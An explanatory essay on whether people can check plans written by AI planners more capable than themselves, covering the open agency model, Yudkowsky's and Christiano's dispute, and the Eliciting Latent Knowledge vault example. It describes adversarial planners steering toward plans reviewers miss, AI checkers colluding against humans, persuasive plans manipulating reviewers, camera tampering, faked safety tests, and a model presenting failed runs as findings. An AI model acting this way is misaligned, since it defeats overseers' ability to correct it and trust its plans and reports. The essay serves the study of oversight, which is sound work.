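# Can people check plans made by AI systems more capable than themselves?

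## What it means to check a plan

Some proposals for using advanced AI safely have an AI system write plans and people decide which ones to carry out. This appeals to AI safety researchers because it leaves the power to act with people even when the AI system plans better than they do. But people's approval is a safeguard only to the extent that they can find a plan's faults by examining it. Otherwise, they are trusting the system that wrote the plan.

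Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for a plan to rebuild its computer systems. The plan has a budget, a timetable and 200 steps, which include copying the patient records to a new database, replacing the login service, moving the laboratory onto new software and switching off 34 old servers. A manager must approve the plan or send it back. She knows the hospital well and has run smaller projects of this kind, but she could not have written this plan herself. Her approval might certify any of four things, and each requires different evidence.

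### Four things approval can certify

The narrowest check is whether the plan is feasible, meaning that the hospital can carry out the steps in the order and time given. Suppose step 41 copies 40 terabytes of records between Friday evening and Monday morning, over a link that carries one gigabit per second. The copy needs about 89 hours and the weekend has about 60, so the step fails. The manager, or a technician she asks, can work this out with a calculator, without judging whether the rebuild is a good idea. A plan with more steps is generally less likely to be feasible, though. If each step has a 99% chance of working, and the steps fail independently of one another, there is only about a 13% chance that all 200 will work.

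Even if the hospital can carry out the steps, they may not have the predicted effects. The plan might include a forecast that a blood result will reach the doctor in 5 minutes instead of the current 40. That could be right if slow software causes the delay, but not if results sit unread because nobody has time to look at the screen. The manager cannot tell which is true from the plan alone, but she can install the new software on one ward and time how long results take to reach the doctor.

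A forecast covers only the effects that the plan names, but the plan may also have other, harmful effects. Suppose one of the old servers runs a forgotten script that sends new allergy records to the pharmacy every night, and no document mentions it. Switching off that server is feasible, and the laboratory results arrive faster, as forecast, but the pharmacy now hands out drugs without the latest allergy records. To certify that a plan has no such effects, a manager would have to rule out harm in everything the plan touches. If she finds none, she cannot easily tell whether there is none or she stopped looking too soon. The trial on one ward helps only if the harm appears on that ward before the trial ends.

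Last, the manager has to judge whether the plan's outcome is desirable, even if she knows every consequence. The rebuilt system might record what each nurse does minute by minute, which some administrators would welcome and many nurses would not. Knowing more about databases would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on what the hospital is for and whose wishes count. The judgment is harder when the outcome is unlike anything the people approving the plan have lived with.

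In practice, one signature usually covers all four. A plan can therefore be called "checked by a person" when someone has examined its feasibility but nobody has examined its further effects.

### Planners, reviewers and the ways approval fails

A *plan* is a sequence of actions, with a stated purpose, that is proposed before anyone acts on it. The system that writes it is the *planner*. The person who approves or rejects it, alone or with colleagues and tools, is the *reviewer*. A *superhuman planner* makes better plans in some domain than any of its reviewers could. A system can be superhuman in one domain but not in another. In a hospital rebuild, which spans several domains, the same system may be superhuman at moving databases and poor at predicting how nurses will respond to a new screen.

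A *false approval* occurs when a reviewer accepts a faulty plan. A reviewer can avoid false approvals by rejecting every plan, so the false approval rate means little unless we also know roughly how many good plans the same reviewer approves.

The rate of false approvals depends heavily on the kind of planner. A *fallible planner* makes mistakes but is not trying to get bad plans approved. An *adversarial planner* selects or words its plans so that harmful ones pass review. Suppose a planner could write a thousand versions of the hospital plan, 100 of them harmful, and the manager would catch 95 of those. If a fallible planner in effect draws one version at random, the chance of a false approval is 5 in 1,000, or half a percent. An adversarial planner that can predict which five she will miss offers one of them, and the chance rises to 100%. Her skill is the same in both cases, so a reviewer's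 record against honest mistakes is weak evidence of how she would do against deception.

A *specification* helps most against both kinds of planner. It states exactly what a result must satisfy, so a reviewer can check the result against it. "Every record in the old database appears unchanged in the new one" is a specification, and a computer can test it in an afternoon. "The rebuild improves care" is only a purpose, and people could propose several incompatible specifications for it.

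### Why checking might be easier than planning

The main reason for hope that people can check such plans is the *verification-generation gap*, the claim that checking a solution is easier than producing one. In sudoku, for example, the solver starts from a few given digits and has to fill a 9-by-9 grid so that each row, column and 3-by-3 box contains the digits 1 to 9. A hard puzzle may take an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished grid takes a few minutes and no talent for sudoku, because a person only has to compare it with the given digits and read through the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

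The difference widens as the puzzle grows. On a grid with n² rows and n² columns, the checker looks at each of the n⁴ cells three times, once each for its row, column and box, or 3n⁴ looks in total. The work of checking grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the number of ways to fill the blanks grows exponentially with the number of blanks. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly in this sense.

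Checking a sudoku works because the rules completely specify a correct answer, so any grid that passes is right. The checker doesn't need to know anything about the solver's motives or ability. The hospital manager has something close to such a specification for the copying of records, but nothing like it for the forgotten allergy script, because nobody has written down everything the old servers do.

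Checking a plan can also be easier than writing it and still take too long. If a team of reviewers would need 10,000 hours to write a plan and 1,000 hours to check it, a manager with one free week cannot check it.

### The open agency model

The question arises most directly in a design that Eric Drexler set out in *The Open Agency Model* while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler contrasted it with a single powerful agent that forms its own goals, makes plans nobody else can see and then acts on them. In an open agency, people supply the goal as a prompt, and generative models, which produce text or images on request, return many different plans. Most are discarded. Independent evaluators compare the rest and help people choose. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under a budget and a schedule, while monitors report back so that people can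 revise it. Drexler meant the design for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug. Arbitrarily capable models could fill any of the roles it describes.

Plans in this design have to be readable, since other systems must act on them, and Drexler called poorly explained plans "good candidates for rejection". But Drexler claimed only "with caveats" that people could interpret them, and a plan that a machine can execute may be far too long or too technical for a person. One reader who defended the model in the comments under the post conceded that people could not check the terabytes of instructions for surgery by nanomachines and would "need to have other AIs do it". The reader suggested giving the same problem to ten or twenty other models to see whether any of them proposed a significantly different plan.

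In that version, the human reviewer mostly examines the evaluators' reports, so approval is only as reliable as the evaluators are competent and independent. Agreement among twenty models is strong evidence if they would make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they learned from the same data and share a blind spot. Another commenter worried that pressures such as competition for larger budgets could divert the whole arrangement from its purpose even if each system in it mostly behaved well.

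### The dispute

Those who think review can work argue that a reviewer can be less capable than the planner, because checking work is easier than producing it in much of science and engineering. People can also divide a plan into parts, test it on a small scale first, and have AI systems criticize one another's proposals. On this view, a weaker reviewer's approval can be evidence of a plan's quality.

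Skeptics argue that the plans most worth requesting from a superhuman planner will depend on knowledge its reviewers lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, has made this argument using nanotechnology as the example. An adversarial planner would make checking even harder by steering toward whatever its reviewers overlook. Skeptics and their opponents have disagreed even about everyday goods, such as whether buyers can tell a good air conditioner from a bad one.

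### Where AI planners stood in late 2026

The dispute matters in practice because people no longer plan better than AI systems in every domain. Which of the two plans better depends largely on whether a computer can score the result.

On work that can be checked, AI systems have caught up with skilled people or passed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat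 the skilled people who tried them.

AI systems can also outperform people at planning research when a benchmark measures the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults in a language model, including deception and flattery of the user. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them. They warned that on research tasks without such a measure, flawed human judgment could miss an automated researcher's errors.

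Results are worse on ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which counts against using AI evaluators to help choose between plans.

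*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistakenly set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily have accepted this finding. Someone caught the error by asking why so many runs had come back empty.

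AI systems are also weak at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gains, after using thousands of dollars of computing time in experiments. Similarly, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

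The closest thing to a direct contest between human and AI plans comes from political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Graders, some doctoral candidates and some AI models, compared each proposal with a condensed paper by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important. The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but nearly all the models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder on design. The models still mostly lost on the importance of the question.

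Roughly, the judgment about design is whether a plan will do what it promises, and the judgment about importance is whether the result is worth having. The human graders showed no consistent agreement with one another on importance, so the models' loss there is hard to interpret. Hall and Myers wondered whether the quality of a research question is definite enough for a model to aim at.

The unevenness probably comes from how companies train these systems. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The method needs a reliable way to score answers, and as Newsroom America noted, it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. AI systems have therefore tended to overtake people first in the domains where checking is easiest. This partly helps the hospital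 manager, since a planner is most likely to outperform her on steps that a computer can test. It also means that nobody has a good way to measure the planner's ability on the other steps. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a planner could become superhuman at foreseeing a plan's further effects before any measurement showed it.

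## A nanotechnology plan that no one can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example of a plan that people could not check is a design for nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of large molecules. It appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. In it, he lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone. Much of the list is about how hard it is to give such a system safe goals. Those goals would matter much less if people could reliably spot a dangerous plan before anyone acted on it, but in a handful of the points Yudkowsky argues that they could not.

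### The argument

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI system designs some DNA sequences and emails them to companies that make proteins to order. Someone who doesn't know what the proteins are for mixes them in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory that builds more capable machines. Yudkowsky describes this as an attack, but the system could also submit the same steps for approval, with a note saying that the machines will do something useful. The reviewers would have only the note and the long DNA sequences to judge the plan by.

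Yudkowsky considers such drastic plans because he thinks the first group with a powerful AI system must use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one. He calls this a *pivotal act*. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He doesn't recommend doing this, and thinks it would take slightly more power than a real pivotal act.

Yudkowsky argues that a planner smarter than its reviewers in some domain considers options that never occur to them, so they cannot run through the alternatives in their heads. Its plan also takes effect in the real world, which people understand only in part. A biologist can read every letter of a DNA sequence without being able to tell what the protein will do in a beaker, let alone in soil or in someone's lungs. Finally, a plan worth asking for depends on something people don't know, at the least that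 these actions lead to the result they want. Their own knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whatever else the actions will do. If people could trace all the effects of a system's plans in advance, Yudkowsky says, the system would have to be "much weaker than humans in that domain". He concludes that people cannot check any plan powerful enough for a pivotal act.

For the last premise to support the argument, the plan must depend on facts that reviewers could not confirm even with the plan in front of them. It is not enough that reviewers don't already know those facts. Someone who has solved a sudoku knows something the checker doesn't, but the checker can confirm the solution in minutes.

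Yudkowsky gives the example of showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, and the hot gas releases heat outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into an indoor coil, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and absorbs heat from the room. Someone who didn't know that compressing a gas heats it, or that evaporation cools, would see a pump and some bent pipe and have no reason to expect cold air.

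An earlier version, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), compared the air conditioner with a simpler way to cool a house, which was to run cold river water over its surfaces. People of the eleventh century might not have thought of the river scheme, but they would have seen its merit as soon as someone described it. So Yudkowsky accepts that reviewers can recognize some plans they couldn't have invented, but he claims that the plans that matter most will be more like the air conditioner. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks the river scheme is the usual case, because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research.

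### How much approval tells anyone

Suppose that 10% of a planner's plans are harmful and that the reviewer approves 95% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, she approves 855 of the 900 good ones. If the harmful plans look much like the good ones to her, she might also approve 90 of those 100. Of the 945 plans she approved, 9.5% would be harmful, compared with 10% before she read anything. If she instead catches 90 of the 100 harmful plans, 10 of the 865 plans she approves are harmful, or about 1.2%.

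The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of harm after approval = odds of harm before × (share of harmful plans approved ÷ share of good plans approved)

The ratio in brackets is about 0.95 for the first reviewer and 0.11 for the second. If it were exactly 1, she would learn nothing from the approval. If Yudkowsky is right about nanotechnology, the ratio for such plans is close to 1, because reviewers cannot see what makes the harmful ones harmful. They may still feel confident about a plan they have approved, but almost all of that confidence comes from what they thought of the planner beforehand, so their approval amounts to trust in the planner.

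The share of an AI's plans that are harmful matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Yudkowsky thinks that an AGI built with present methods would almost certainly be lethal. If 99% of its plans were harmful, the reviewer who catches nine harmful plans in ten would still face a 91% chance that an approved plan was harmful. To bring that below 5%, she would have to catch about 99.95% of them. So part of the disagreement about review is about how dangerous the planner is. The same reviewer is a useful safeguard if the planner is mostly reliable but a poor one if it is nearly always dangerous, even when it isn't choosing plans she will miss.

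Reviewers can also question the system about its plan. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016) that, as part of building a safe AGI for limited tasks, people should be able to confirm that a plan is acceptable by asking the system a series of further questions. This helps if harmful plans lead to worse answers than good ones do. With a fallible planner they often will, since questions may reveal that it never considered where the machines go after they finish their work. An adversarial planner can prepare equally good answers for harmful plans and good ones.

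### Ruling out a catastrophe without knowing every effect

Yudkowsky's standard, knowing *all* the effects of a plan, is higher than the one people set for each other. A city that approves a bridge tries to make sure it won't fall down, but can't foresee everything it will do to traffic, house prices and wildlife. Yudkowsky anticipates this comparison and replies that nobody could guarantee they had foreseen all the effects of a plan by an equally smart person who was trying to fool them. He is right, but people often need a guarantee only against the worst effects.

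People can sometimes put a limit on the harm a plan could do without understanding how the plan works. Suppose a planner designs a battery for the electricity grid with an unfamiliar chemistry. An engineer may not know why it performs so well, but she can still estimate from the mass of its materials how much energy they would release if everything burned at once. That estimate holds however the battery fails, so she can use it to insist on enough distance from the nearest houses.

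No such limit applies to machines that copy themselves, like those in Yudkowsky's scenario. If one machine weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and the number of machines doubled every hour, they would together weigh more than a tonne after 60 hours, unless they ran out of materials. Reviewers could reject every plan that involves self-copying machines without reading the rest. That would be a sound rule, but it would exclude the plans that Yudkowsky thinks a group would need. He holds that anything whose weakness makes it safe is also too weak to stop others from building a dangerous AI.

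Chess is another case in which someone can know the risks without knowing the details. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2015 that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board, because it acts only through its moves. He added that no domain is completely sealed, since every game and every computer is part of the real world, and a smart enough player might find a way out.

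His 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, uses chess to argue for pessimism. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares observe that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. They are equally sure that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity, though they cannot say how. They call the overall result an "easy call" and the details "hard calls". But the chess prediction is easy because everyone knows that Stockfish is trying to win, whereas people reviewing a plan are partly trying to find out what the planner is trying to do. The analogy is good evidence that a capable planner will achieve its goal, but it gives little evidence about whether reviewers could notice that the goal was harmful.

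Even an honest planner's design can get past safety limits if it causes harm in a way that nobody listed. In 1930, for example, the chemist Thomas Midgley demonstrated a new refrigerant by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. Refrigerants at the time were often poisonous or flammable. This one was neither, so it passed the tests that people knew to apply, and anyone could feel that air conditioners using it worked. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that gases of this family destroy the ozone layer, a danger that nobody had hidden.

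Christiano raises a similar difficulty in his reply to Yudkowsky. He says people could not recognize the consequences of some bad actions for many years, and by then the world may have become too complex for them to judge whether those consequences are good. He considers this problem at least as serious as those in *AGI Ruin*.

### Whether anyone needs a single decisive plan

That reply, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), came out two weeks after the list and accepts much of it. Christiano agrees that AI systems could permanently take power from people, and that people must get safety right on the first attempt that could be fatal. His main objection to the argument about plans is that people don't need a pivotal act. AI systems that do what their developers intend could reduce the danger bit by bit, by advancing safety research and convincingly showing governments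 the risks. They could also take the opportunities that a hostile system would otherwise use to grow rapidly. None of these contributions has to be decisive. A reviewer could then reject any plan whose worst case she couldn't limit, because she would lose only some progress and other plans would remain.

Christiano also expects people to get feedback before AI systems produce dangerous plans. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and he argues that this training weeds out systems that hide what they can do. He expects that by the time a system can design nanotechnology, earlier systems will have done something slightly less impressive, and people will have seen how their plans turned out. Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will provide information, and MIRI's list states this explicitly. But the list also argues that some problems will first appear only when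 a system is strong enough to defeat its makers. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how far lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

Finally, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how an AI system would come to build something like nanotechnology. Yudkowsky pointed out that developers can't train a system through a million failed attempts to build it. Christiano expects them to train systems on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, and then to combine those abilities in large projects, at first with many people involved. In a nanotechnology project, one group of systems might predict how a protein folds, another might make the protein, and a third might measure it, which would expose mistakes in the prediction. Reviewers would then receive a plan whose parts had mostly been tested.

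Reviewers would still have to worry that proteins that are harmless individually could form something dangerous together. Later steps would also depend on the results of experiments done during the project, so no complete plan would exist at the start. Reviewers who approve such a project only once, before it begins, are trusting the planner with every later decision. They keep more control if they approve it in stages, as long as no single stage is irreversible.

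*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports an informal 2022 survey in which eight safety researchers at Google's AI laboratory rated each of Yudkowsky's points. They broadly agreed that a powerful AI would search options people don't, and that human weaknesses would make it hard to contain. But they split over his conclusion that no plan people can check is powerful enough to save the world. One rejected it on the grounds that checking a plan is easier than producing one. Another rejected it because it assumes that a pivotal act is necessary, which was among the points the group disagreed with most.

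One researcher mostly agreed that people cannot judge a plan by its consequences, but suggested judging the reasoning behind it instead. The eight anonymous respondents are a small sample from one company, and some rated one-sentence summaries of the points. They also said that people often accepted a statement but doubted that it added much risk, and a single score could not record both. Still, their answers suggest that someone can accept most of Yudkowsky's premises about what planners know but reject his conclusion about review.

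In *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong writer lc compared both essays with the events of the four years since and judged that Christiano's had held up better. Companies do now train models on large numbers of short tasks, and the models' first important uses have been in close collaboration with people.

lc called the point about understandable plans "straightforwardly wrong", citing computer security. AI models were much better than lc at finding weaknesses in software, but as of April 2026, lc would have understood almost everything they did if they had explained it along the way. They were better because of their speed and stamina, which let them read an entire program and try dozens of attacks while lc slept.

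This is good evidence that a planner can outperform its reviewers without knowing anything they couldn't follow. It is weaker evidence about whether reviewers can tell which plans to approve, because people can test a claimed software weakness by trying it. The models were also explaining their work to someone they were helping, so we can learn little from the example about an adversarial planner, which would choose what to explain.

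A commenter who defended Yudkowsky wrote that people might in principle understand a design for the machines that destroy GPUs, but that it could plausibly take them months or years. They would have to establish that the machines attack only GPUs, and not people or the AI system's own off switch. Another commenter doubted that feedback from weaker systems would give enough warning, because danger might stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise steeply, even if ability grew at a constant rate. Each model would pass its safety tests, until one could fake the results for long enough to interfere with the training of its successors.

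According to a Lawfare review, the book's thesis depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If people use the AI systems built before then to improve their methods of review, they will be better equipped to check a nanotechnology plan than today's reviewers are.

If AI development were paused so that human researchers could solve the safety problem, institutions would still have to check the researchers' work, as a commenter under *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us* noted. If they couldn't recognize good safety research by people, even with plenty of time, a long pause wouldn't help much. Checking people's work is comparable to checking an AI's when the concern is honest mistakes, but less so when it is deliberate deception, since a human researcher seldom wants the whole project to fail.

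### Asking other AI systems to check

If people can't follow a nanotechnology plan, perhaps another AI system can. Suppose an AI checker, like the human reviewer in the earlier calculation, catches 90% of harmful plans and passes 95% of good ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. Of 100 harmful plans, 10 get past the person and 1 gets past both, along with about 812 good plans. The chance that an approved plan is harmful falls from 1.2% to about 0.12%. But if the checker misses the same harmful plans as the person, all 10 still get through.

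Yudkowsky objects that a checker might pass a harmful plan on purpose. He imagines a planner that secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and a checker that secretly wants paperclips. The planner commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can examine the planner's code and confirm that it will keep the promise, both do better by cooperating. People can't read the code that well, so they are left out of the deal. In another version, the planner makes no such commitment but hides in its design a new superintelligence programmed to divide the universe between itself and the checker. A superhuman checker would see this and approve the design, but human reviewers would miss the hidden superintelligence.

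Christiano replied that near-future AI systems will be too messy to reason about one another's code like this, and will have to judge one another by behavior, much as people do. This reply answers the first version better than the second, in which the checker only has to understand a design well enough to see how it would benefit from that design.

His other reply, which applies to both versions, is that developers can use training to select a checker for what it does, whatever it wants. They can keep searching until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. A checker that let harmful plans through in the hope of a share would then lose out in training to one that pointed out the flaws. The DeepMind researchers were divided here as well. One found it hard to imagine sufficiently intelligent systems playing any game people intended, and another doubted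 that Yudkowsky's point applied to debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a person.

Christiano's method requires people to tell a compelling objection from a merely impressive one. This is easier than finding the flaw themselves, because the checker tells them where to look. For an objection about materials or quantities, that may be enough. But if the objection depends on undiscovered physics, the reviewers can't tell which machine is right, just as a thirteenth-century visitor couldn't settle a disagreement about how an air conditioner works.

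### Plans that act on their readers

Having AI systems plan while people act assumes that a plan does nothing until someone carries it out. But people have to read a plan to review it, and what they read can change their minds, so a plan can have effects before anyone carries it out. A planner that understood its reviewers well enough could write something that led them to approve a harmful plan or take some other action. MIRI's list suggests that a much smarter system could probably escape people's control just by producing outputs for them to look at.

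This is what the air conditioner illustrates in that list. Yudkowsky thinks people know very little about human minds, and he cites optical illusions and hypnosis as signs of how strangely minds can behave. A superhuman persuader might use regularities in human thinking that we haven't discovered, and we could watch it work without understanding why.

There is only a little evidence for this. The Spectator recounts a 2002 experiment in which a person played an AI confined to a box and tried to persuade someone over text chat to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had two hours and nothing of value to offer them. At least two of them opened the box. Because the conversations remained private, nobody else can examine what changed their minds, and the gatekeepers risked nothing by letting out a fictional AI. AI Frontiers reports a more recent case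 from the book, in which a language model with an account on the social network X asked its followers for money to hire a server. It came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that what an AI system writes can affect what people do with real money, but a public appeal for donations is very different from deceiving a careful reviewer.

Persuasion could make review worse than choosing plans at random. Suppose that 10% of plans are harmful. These are written to appeal to the reviewer and pass 99% of the time, while good plans admit their difficulties and pass only 50% of the time. About 18% of the approved plans will then be harmful.

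How likely this is depends on how the planner chooses among plans. It could rank them by what would happen if people carried them out, or by what would happen if people read them. Only the second method favors plans because they manipulate the reader, and a planner can write plans without using it. But if developers train a planner by rewarding it whenever reviewers like its plans, they are rewarding it for its effect on readers, whatever they meant to reward.

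Christiano argues that people might get useful plans from AI systems before the systems become dangerously persuasive. He thinks a mind with roughly human strengths would become superhuman at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and that either could come first. But developers train their systems mainly for research and give them tools for it, and many systems can work on a research problem together. He also weakly suspects that AI has more of a natural advantage in research, because people evolved to influence one another and not to do science.

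In the 2026 discussion, lc made a similar argument based on what companies train models to do. lc said that spending on software skills has improved those skills much faster than any others, and that the models are not learning to manipulate people into doing arbitrary things. Another commenter replied that companies cannot improve one skill far beyond the rest, and that models trained to be good software engineers have also become good lawyers.

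## A diamond, a vault and cameras that can be fooled

An AI system can also get a bad plan approved by tampering with the evidence its reviewers look at. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021), which describes an imaginary SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond.

Nobody knows how to work the vault's machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system runs it. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the cameras will show if the system carries out the plan. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, but people can say whether the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the plan whose predicted footage that model rates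 highest.

Suppose one plan traps the thief in a corridor. Under another, the thief leaves with the diamond and a photograph of it covers the camera lens. The predicted footage shows a diamond on a pedestal in both cases, so the reviewers rate the plans equally. The system chooses plans by how they look on camera, and a photograph may be much easier to arrange than a trap. It is therefore in effect an adversarial planner, even though it has no wish to deceive anyone.

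### Why more cameras are not enough

Adding sensors makes the reviewers harder to fool, but only up to a point. If one plan in 100 fools any given camera, and the cameras fail independently, only one plan in a million fools three of them. All the readings reach the reviewers through some shared component, such as the computer that displays them. If one plan in 10,000 takes over that computer, at least one in 10,000 will fool the reviewers, however many cameras they install. They can protect the computer too, but a more capable system may find a weak point that they haven't thought of.

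Sending someone to inspect the vault has the same problem. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the system overpowers the inspector and writes the inspection report itself. They still think setting up many independent sensors is sensible, but they want a method that works however capable the system becomes. They consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors while a powerful system keeps searching for ways around them.

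### Asking the predictor

The predictor may already contain the fact that the reviewers need. It has to take account of the photograph to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken the real one. Otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Christiano and his coauthors call the task of getting such facts out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge*. The reviewers need only an honest answer to a question like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", not an understanding of how the thief got in.

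Information inside a model doesn't automatically appear in its answers. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while the models were still writing them. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable text is according to a model, rose in all 19 models after the change, but almost none could say what had happened. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed it to an innocent cause such as a typo.

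Christiano and his coauthors examine a remedy called a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers would train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI system runs the vault and people can see exactly what happened, including any clumsy attempts to block the camera. They would then hope that it also answers honestly in hard cases.

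But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has worked out about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
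|---|---|---|---|
| The thief gives up | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph over the lens | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can give correct answers for the cases without a photograph, but the two reporters agree in those cases, so training on those answers doesn't favor the direct translator. If people sometimes answer wrongly, training even favors the human simulator, because that reporter copies their mistakes.

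*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose an evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will simulate the evaluator. The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often such training would fail. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the system and favor some ways of reaching an answer over others.

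### Two attempts to favor the honest reporter

Christiano and his coauthors proposed several ways to favor the direct translator, and rejected a method if they could describe any plausible world in which it produced a dishonest reporter. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong, but give little evidence of how likely it is.

One proposal is to collect better training answers from a trusted person who runs the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer and is penalized, while the direct translator answers correctly.

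The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check for all 100 weaknesses. It would notice weakness 9 and match the direct translator on every trick a human operator could devise. But it would miss a trick that relied on physics no person understands, such as an obscure behavior of transistors. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, which would make the training cases harder. But the same gap would remain if the predictor learned about the world more efficiently than people with assistants could.

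Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor presumably works out what happens to the diamond before it works out the later footage. A direct translator can stop once it reaches the theft, but a human simulator also needs the footage, because its answer depends on what the person will see. Developers could penalize a reporter for all the computation its answer depends on, including the predictor's, which should give the simulator a larger penalty.

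This fails with a cautious thief, who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever and will steal the real one only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the theft will happen. A dishonest reporter could therefore answer "yes" as soon as it detected either that the diamond was safe or that people would think so. It would often finish sooner than the honest reporter and receive a smaller penalty.

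The problem may still be solvable. The researchers couldn't rule out a set of training cases on which answering honestly would take the least computation, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

### Experiments with faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that contains an object called Diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" each run a few commands, and then three measurements check the shine of the shiniest object, the hardness of the hardest, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one program, the protector changes the vault so that it always reports a high shine and prints "Diamond". The robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements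 pass even though the diamond is gone.

The training data had 5,000 simple programs with reliable measurements and 20,000 harder ones. In a tenth of the harder programs, all three measurements passed even though there was no diamond. The detection methods had to rank harder programs that really kept the diamond above those that only appeared to, without access to the true answers for those programs. Four methods beat the simple baselines.

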